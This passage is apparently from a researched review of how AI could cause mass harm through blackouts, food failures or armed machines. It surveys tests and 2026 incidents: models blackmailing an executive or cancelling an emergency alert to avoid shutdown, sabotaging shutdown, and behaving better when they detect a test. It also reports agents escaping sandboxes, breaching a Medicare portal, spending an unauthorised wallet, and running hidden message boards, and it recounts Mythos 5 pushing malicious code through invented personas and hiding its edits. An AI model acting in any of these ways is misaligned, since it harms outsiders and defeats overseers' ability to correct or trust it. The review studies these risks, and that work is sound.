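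However, AI models are better at breaking into a network than at continuing the attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) automatically built 1,148 test networks and found a large gap between a model's early progress and its ability to keep going through several computers in a row. It was published in August, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so the gap may have narrowed since. The gap matters a lot for indirect routes, because causing a famine would take months of disruption.

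### Biology and persuasion

Engineered disease causes most of the deaths in the published takeover stories, and AI companies test whether their models could help people make biological weapons. By December 2025, models were outperforming experts with doctorates on some biology and chemistry tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

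Mythos 5.2, released in November, did slightly better, but Anthropic again rated it below those experts. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complains that the company doesn't make clear what result would have changed its assessment. These tests mostly measure how much a model helps a person. A self-directed AI would have to find someone to carry out the work, or a laboratory it could run by itself.

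Finding people depends partly on persuading them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. The models changed opinions, mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But changing someone's opinion on a political issue is not the same as getting them to act.

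Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring action in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was more successful than humans paid to persuade, even when its advice cost the quiz-takers money.

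In the best-known hiring test, from 2023, researchers checking GPT-4 before its release had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve one of the picture puzzles that keep bots off websites. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the website for the model, which today's agents would not need. But the job took only a minute and looked harmless, and nobody appears to have tested whether an AI could recruit dozens of strangers, keep them working for months and stop them from comparing what they know. Such a test would be hard to run ethically.

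### Blackmail and a cancelled emergency alert

The most discussed propensity test is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, the model works for an invented firm, can read and send email, and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

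Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The team then varied the pressures on models in a related scenario where they could leak secret documents to a competitor. Some models leaked the documents when they faced replacement, even if the company's goals matched their own, and others did so when the company's goals had changed, even if they weren't going to be replaced. When the team removed both pressures, the models behaved well.

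In a further scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him, and an automatic alert has gone out to the emergency services. The model can cancel alerts because the company wanted it to deal with false alarms. It also has information that he was about to replace it with a system that has the opposite goal. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

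This is the propensity test that most resembles an indirect route, because the model has no weapon or body and the man dies when a safety system he depends on stops working. But the model makes a single decision about one man, with the fatal option already set up. To cut off a city's water supply, a model would have to find the controls, then keep engineers from turning the water back on.

Lynch and colleagues called this scenario extremely contrived and said they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. They had deliberately removed easy ways for the model to protect its goal without causing harm. They also said that putting the affair next to the shutdown plan in a handful of emails might have prompted the model to use the affair, by making it seem meant to be used.

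### Nuclear crises and an empty lake

Other simulations have far higher stakes, but the choices in them are more like moves in a game. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, even from a peaceful start. Nuclear attacks were rare and happened most often with a version of GPT-4 that had received no safety training.

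The more capable models available by 2026 were hardly more peaceful. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when a deadline meant that it was about to lose.

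Most of these were limited strikes on military targets, which would put far less soot into the air than the burning cities in the famine models. All-out attacks on cities were much rarer. Payne's models also had full authority to launch, while RAND treats such authority as one of several ways an AI might start a nuclear war. A high rate of escalation is also hard to judge without a comparison with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices but differed a good deal on particular actions.

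In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, in which an agent working alone had to weigh its task against the risk of catastrophe. Some agents took the catastrophic action without anyone steering them towards it. Some took it even though a superior had forbidden it, and then lied about what they had done. Models that were better at reasoning often behaved worse.

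None of these crises begins with food. A study that does is *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, in which five AI fishers share a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Together the fishers can take 50 tonnes a month for ever, or 10 tonnes each. Suppose each takes 12 instead:

- Month 1: 100 − 60 = 40 tonnes left, which grow to 80.
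- Month 2: 80 − 60 = 20 tonnes left, which grow to 40.
- Month 3: the fishers want 60 tonnes, and only 40 remain.

If each agent overfishes by just two tonnes, the lake is empty within three months. Most of the 15 models emptied it or one of the study's other shared resources, and even the best model sustained them in fewer than 54% of runs. Emptying the lake was not any agent's goal, so the test resembles the grain-trading system in the hypothetical food crisis more closely than the nuclear games do. The models did better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. This remedy is simple, but in a real market somebody would have to think of it beforehand. The models are now more than two years old, and today's could probably do the arithmetic easily.

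### The objection that the tests are theatre

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield's team thinks some AI studies make the same mistake by relying on a few memorable examples, leaving out control conditions and describing models as if they had human motives.

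That criticism fits some studies better than others. Lynch and colleagues ran a control condition, which is the most useful part of their study because it shows that the pressures caused the behaviour. But a model trained on thrillers may recognise the scenario as a thriller and continue the plot. This explanation is even more plausible for the nuclear games, since players of a war game aren't expected to surrender on the first turn.

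Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change the result. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged only seven. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the sabotage stopped. They concluded that o3 had been confused about which instruction mattered more, and had no drive to survive.

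That explanation is convincing for the maths problems, but the behaviour could still be harmful, because instructions in real workplaces are often ambiguous too. If a system misunderstands an order to stop and keeps the pumps running, it is as hard to switch off at that moment as one that is trying to preserve itself.

A contrived situation could also come up often in real use. If AI agents handled a billion tasks a day, a one-in-a-million situation would arise a thousand times a day. The tests identify situations to worry about, but they can't measure how common those situations are or how often a model in real use would misbehave.

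### Models that recognise a test

The best test results might be play-acting, just as the worst might be. Newer Claude models behave much better than their predecessors in many tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

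The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason. OpenAI has the same difficulty, and says its newer models can often tell when somebody is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

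The blackmail study shows how much this could matter. In one version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Imagine a model with the same two rates that recognises 96% of its tests. Testers would see it misbehave in

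0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55.1% ≈ 8.4%

of runs, although in real use the rate might be 55%. Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this. Considering that a situation might be a test is much weaker than concluding that it is one, and a model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. The calculation shows only that a low score and a dangerous model are compatible.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2 acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.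 People outside the company therefore can't correct the test results for this effect.

One way to find out is to make the model less aware that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reran some of its tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of them, though generally no more than older models did. So part of its good behaviour depended on knowing about the test, but much of its improvement over older models was real. The method works only for signals that researchers have found, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

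In a July 2026 test, Mythos 5's actions affected a real software project. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found afterwards that newer models behaved better. Although both have access to the same models, they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

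Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. If a model attacks people it believes are simulated, that is still a warning sign, because it could mistakenly believe the same of real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that people were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

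Unplanned misbehaviour may be the most informative kind, because nobody has scripted a scenario for the model to follow. In one capability test, the AI Security Institute accidentally set an impossible task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert in the institute's systems. It did no damage, but the testers, who had meant to measure a skill, instead learned something about the model's propensity to misbehave.

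Testers also rely on a model's written reasoning, which is often how they learn that it suspects a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If models stop writing down their suspicions, the 96% could fall without any model becoming less suspicious. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour as low, but until August 2026 it had called it "very low".

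### Five hours and a year

The blackmail studies and nuclear games test the first of the six links from cause to catastrophe, a harmful aim or error, but they give the model the access it needs. The cyber ranges test whether a model can gain access, the second link, when it has been assigned an aim. Cooling Tower also involves the third link, a physical effect, but only in simulation. The shared-lake test includes both a harmful error and a food supply that fails, but it has only five fishers and nobody tries to stop them.

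No published test covers a sustained attack on food or climate. None has required a model to keep a power grid down while crews repaired it, or to block grain shipments while officials looked for the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy lasted 5.3 hours. In the simulations by Blouin and colleagues, a power failure led to famine when repairs took a year, about 1,650 times as long as that run.

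At the price of that run, a year of continuous work by one copy would cost about $83,000, so computing power does not prevent a longer test. The difficulty is providing realistic human opposition. The test would need engineers, grain traders and ministers who spend months learning from each failure, disconnecting equipment and changing their plans. Researchers could use AI models to play those parts and connect them to an existing food model such as Blouin's. They would probably have to keep some of the results secret, since a list of the most effective attacks would be useful to people planning one. The models would also very likely detect that it was a test.

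## What AI agents and armed machines have done in the real world

In 2026 several tests of AI agents affected organisations that had no part in them. The best-known case became public in July. During a security test, an agent running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models broke out of its closed-off environment, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Armed machines have a longer and much deadlier record, nearly all of it from wars in which people gave the orders.

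### OpenAI's nineteen cases

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents doing things nobody had authorised. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. Another was looking up public data when it got into internal systems and changed them. A third paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned".

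These agents broke rules to finish ordinary tasks, not to hurt anyone. They still count as self-directed by the test of who chose the harmful step, because no person told them to take the data or the money.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suspects that training taught them to do this. OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models' work. If a grader misses an agent's cheating, the agent gets a good mark and becomes more likely to cheat again. The grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's answers as correct. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. On 6 October, however, one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

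Scientific American reports that the agents also used one of OpenAI's internal software systems as a message board for weeks, sharing login details and assigning jobs to one another. OpenAI rebuilt the system, cancelled the login details and deleted the board. The agents then made a new board by another method and carried on.

That is the closest recorded example of an opponent that responds when people repair the damage, which the food models leave out. But it happened inside one company's computers, and the company could have switched the agents off at any time.

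### Eighty-three days to report a break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

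OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email.

The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept its access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said nobody believed it had reached personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He called the breach unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth,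 2026) adds that it may have affected three other government systems.

The direct harm was therefore slight, but a delay of 83 days would matter a great deal if an agent had got into something more important. People notice a blackout at once, but they might not notice an agent that had gained access to a grid's computers and left them running normally, which is when it would be easiest to stop.

### Mythos 5 and the software project

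In the most thoroughly investigated case, from Britain in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked seven models to break into simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off their developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

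In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to an open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

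The institute found that no real-world harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

UK AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. UK AISI also hadn't instructed the agent to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought that necessary for a model trained to behave well.

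Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the worst run to find out what would have stopped it. They took the notes that Mythos 5 had made just before it submitted the code, added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so the replays could not affect anyone. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 added, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

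Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid reasons the team found supported a conclusion that let the model continue.

A larger experiment put eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it received were fake. The newer Claude models may have scored low partly because they are more likely to suspect that they are being tested.

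GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. The same was true of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. For the other five models, the reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back because of an obstacle might attack without one, so it is important to know what AI systems can already reach.

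### Cases that companies kept quiet

These cases are not a fair sample, because companies chose what to publish. Outsiders sometimes found what they had left out. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers showed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not announced the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

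Within days, researchers found traces of the agents on more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and a university's statistics page (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents going rogue under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026).

A company can also miss its own incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. That search had left out a set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four in 481 million is not a useful rate of misbehaviour, because most of the agents in those records probably couldn't reach any outside system.

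Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. In Anthropic's four cases, a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the internet while it had been told it was in a simulation. The British institute had opened the connection on purpose. The OpenAI escape is better evidence of a model's ability to defeat security than the other incidents, which have more to do with the people who left a connection open.

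Most of the detailed accounts come from tests without the usual safeguards, but milder incidents have occurred in ordinary use. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, according to Anthropic. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 cases from public documents, most probably from real use, and warns that companies often publish too little for outsiders to judge the cases.

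Agents probably look better behaved than they are, because some incidents go unreported. The unreported incidents are unlikely to include a famine or blackout, because nobody could keep the effects secret. No published incident involves an AI pursuing mass harm, and none of the agents described here is known to have damaged physical equipment.

### Farms, grids, pumps and laboratories

AI already works alongside much physical equipment, though its access varies greatly. On some farms, driverless tractors prepare the soil, camera-based systems select which plants to spray, and robots milk the cows. Most of these are narrow systems that do one job and can't form a plan as a general agent could, but they become more important if a general agent can send them instructions.

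Two cases show what remote access to farm machinery can do. In 2022 Russian troops stole 27 John Deere machines from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and took some of them as far as Chechnya. Somebody then locked the machines remotely, so the thieves could not use them. The same kind of lock could stop a farmer's own tractor at harvest time. In Switzerland, criminals locked the computer that recorded data from a farmer's milking robot. He could still milk his cows, but without the data he realised too late that a calf had died inside its mother, and he lost the cow as well.

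Grid operators use AI mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Conventional automatic systems and human controllers still operate most circuit breakers. A forecast can do harm if people follow it without checking, but a human controller can ignore it. Water companies use similar software to find leaks and schedule pumps. Scheduling software needs more access than forecasting software because it determines when a machine runs.

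In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, to be able to run the equipment without the AI, and not to let language models make safety decisions. It also recommends sending data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control system. An AI that receives readings from a pump but can't send it commands could cause damage only by persuading a person to act. The guidance is voluntary, and small water companies with few technical staff may find it hard to follow.

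Laboratories have given AI more freedom to act. In 2023 a research system called Coscientist used a language model to plan chemical reactions and run them on automated equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find cheaper ways to make proteins. Staff still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines, so they could see what went in and refuse to load it.

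### People who work for AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and asked people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to restock the shelves, which they did without difficulty. The model lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid.

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise physical jobs, says it has more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries and holds payments until the work is done. It suggests sending someone to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or record an event. There are about 70 profiles for each of the roughly 11,000 advertisements that Semafor counted. Many people seem willing to work for an AI, but profiles are free to create and the site does not say how many jobs people have finished. Even if every profile belonged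 to a reliable worker, they would be a small fraction of the tens of millions of people whom Cotra and Lee guess an AI would need to keep its industry running.

All of these jobs are harmless, and the people doing them usually know they are working for an AI. The best evidence on recruiting strangers for harmful work comes from human employers. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had taken his instructions from an account linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, through messages on Telegram that an AI could have written just as well.

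The case weakens Lee's argument that a system that can't meet anyone would struggle to find accomplices. It also shows how limited such accomplices can be, since the fire did about £1 million of damage and the police caught the men within weeks. To cause a famine, accomplices would have to keep up such work for months without being caught, unless they didn't know what it was for.

Robots may eventually take over some of these jobs, but they are still learning from people. HUMXN (2026), a company that collects training data, announced in October that it would pay for plumbing, electrical work and other home services in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami to record skilled workers for robots to learn from.

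### Drones and robots in war

Small armed drones have become the most important machines on the battlefield in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that these drones caused 60 to 70% of the damage and losses to Russian equipment. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured more than 2,600 by April 2025.

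A pilot normally decides whom each drone attacks and flies it through a video link, which the enemy can jam. Watling and Reynolds found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Manufacturers have responded by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin optical cable, or by adding software that steers it after the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

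The best-known claim that software chose whom to attack, rather than only finishing an attack, comes from Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a connection to an operator had hunted retreating soldiers there in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets on that occasion, or that they had killed anyone. No armed machine is known to have fought in a war on an AI's own initiative.

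Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. That is an enormous number for an army but a small one for an extinction. Suppose an AI had every one of them, and three in four killed one person. To kill everyone on Earth at that rate of production would take

8.2 billion ÷ (0.75 × 4.5 million) ≈ 2,400 years.

This calculation is rough, because some drones kill several people, others return and fly again, and an AI could build more factories. But hunting down every human with machines would still require a huge expansion of industry, as the greenhouse-gas scenario would, although conquest would require far fewer machines.

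Armed drones also depend on people, factories and communications networks. A small one can fly for perhaps 20 or 30 minutes before someone must change its battery, and many of its parts come from factories in China. In July 2025 Starlink, the satellite internet service Ukrainian forces rely on, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukrainian commanders reported that it went down along the entire front and that some units had to fight without drone video.

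Most of the world's robots could not be used as soldiers. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, and most of them stay in one place on a factory floor. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than half of them in China. Humanoid robots are far rarer, and many run for only a few hours on a charge.

### Indirect routes and armed machines compared

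The table compares three indirect routes with armed machines. The entries are judgements based on the evidence for each route, assuming roughly today's technology.

| | Long blackout | Damage to food supplies | Potent greenhouse gases | Armed machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A country or continent, or the world if many grids fail together | Worldwide through trade, worst in countries that import food | Everyone | Wherever machines can travel and recharge |
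| Speed | Starts in seconds, causes famine after months | Months to years | Centuries at the peak output of the old CFC industry | Minutes for one attack, many years to build enough for extinction |
| Visibility | Obvious at once, though the cause may not be | Can look like ordinary business at first | Detectable in the air, but perhaps late | Obvious at once |
| Dependence on people | Low to cause, high if the AI's own computers must keep running | High, through farmers, traders and drivers | High until robots can build and run factories | High, for crews, parts and repairs |
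| Ease of stopping | Often quick by hand, slow if large equipment is destroyed | Moderate, if governments share food and change crops | Possible before release, very hard afterwards | Possible by jamming, shooting or cutting off supplies, harder if machines steer themselves |
| Ability to reach the last survivors | Poor, because some people don't rely on a grid | Poor, because some people grow their own food | Good, if the gas is potent and plentiful enough | Possible in principle, but slow |

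The popular picture of armed machines is right that they can follow people. A family might escape the effects of a blackout by leaving the city for a farm with a well, but armed machines could follow them there if they had the family's location and somewhere to recharge.

Indirect routes can affect many people at once. An attacker can cut off electricity to many houses without sending a machine to each one, and one government's export ban can raise the price of bread in dozens of countries. But the effects of indirect routes depend heavily on how people respond, and people can share food or repair a substation without fighting anyone.

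Of the routes compared, only greenhouse gases would be effective at killing everybody, and that route needs an industry that doesn't exist. Blackouts and food shortages could kill millions while leaving most people alive. They need far less new equipment than a robot army, because people have already built the grids and trade routes that would fail.

### When a blackout meets a drone

An AI might use armed machines to prolong an attack on infrastructure. If it cut off a water supply, armed drones could keep engineers out of the pumping station, and the damage would last for as long as the drones kept working.

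Russian forces left the Ukrainian city of Kherson in November 2022, after damaging its power and water supplies, and have since attacked it from across the river. In May 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian drone operators had deliberately killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city since July 2024, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The drones struck people on foot, in cars and on buses, and hit ambulances. Many residents left. Food was still on sale, but those who stayed had to risk their lives to buy it.

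People flew those drones, and a country supplied them with batteries and spare parts. Kherson also had support from the rest of Ukraine. Volunteers and officials hung nets over roads to catch the drones, and crews kept returning to repair the power lines.

Armed machines could be more useful to an AI for guarding supplies than for hunting people. Suppose a long blackout leaves a region with one working fuel depot. An AI with 500 armed drones could not search every house, but it could guard the depot and decide who gets fuel, and therefore whose tractors run and whose lorries carry food. People might obey the AI to avoid hunger, without any further killing, so it could disempower them with machines at only a few sites.

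Attacking infrastructure can also work against an AI that relies on drones. A widespread blackout would cut power to most of the places where drones charge, stop the factories that make their batteries, and might take down the networks that connect them. The more industry the AI shut down, the sooner its own machines would stop, unless it had a separate supply of power and parts. Gathering that supply would take time and give people another chance to notice.

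An AI might not need drones at the depot. Men with rifles could guard the gate, and unlike drones they would not need recharging. If the AI controlled the fuel, it could pay them with it, though they might keep all of it for themselves.

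## Surveys and forecasts of experts and the public

Pollsters have often asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but rarely how it would do so. Evidence on whether people picture armed machines, a plague or a famine therefore comes from questions mostly written for another purpose.

### Which dangers people have in mind

American adults worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose one, so the poll doesn't show how many worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

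In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction; 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 16% "Robots / artificial intelligence" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Because the last option combined robots with AI, the poll doesn't show how many people had in mind an AI acting without robots, for example by disabling the power grid. An AI that started a nuclear war would also fit two of the options. Some respondents chose indirect routes unrelated to AI, with 11% picking the bees dying out and 7% a solar flare.

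For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated whether they expected various outcomes of AI within ten years. A positive score means that people on average expected the outcome, and a negative score that they didn't. "Is misused by criminals" scored 68%, "determines warfare" 24%, "can no longer be controlled by humans" 18% and "destroys humanity" −20%.

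AI Impacts asked experts more detailed questions in 2023. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. None of the scenarios was about food, electricity or the climate.

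For *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several causes was. The choices included a superintelligence seizing control, a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The 75 people who replied disagreed widely, and no cause stood out as the most likely.

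Even these choices describe who or what would be responsible, not what people would die of. A war, for example, could kill through bombs or hunger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It also found that only 21% had heard of one of the main arguments for the danger, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

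### Robots in films and newspapers

Many people associate AI with robots. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. When asked to describe AI in one word, 37% named a robot or android. When asked which images AI in entertainment brought to mind, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots, the two most common choices. But only 228, or 19%, thought AI could take over the world.

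It is less clear that films create this fear. Among people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24% believed it could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought the portrayal unrealistic. Nader and colleagues call this difference significant, but from the counts they report, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover.

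News images of AI may be showing fewer robots. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that early articles about the institute's work on AI risk all "had a Terminator in it". Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025), in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, studied 818 images from AI articles in six German newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16% of the objects pictured in 2019 and 7% in the year after ChatGPT appeared, while people made up about 45% in both periods. The team suggests that journalists had begun to see AI as an everyday computer program. However, it studied only the quality press, and it cites an automated study of other news images in which robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

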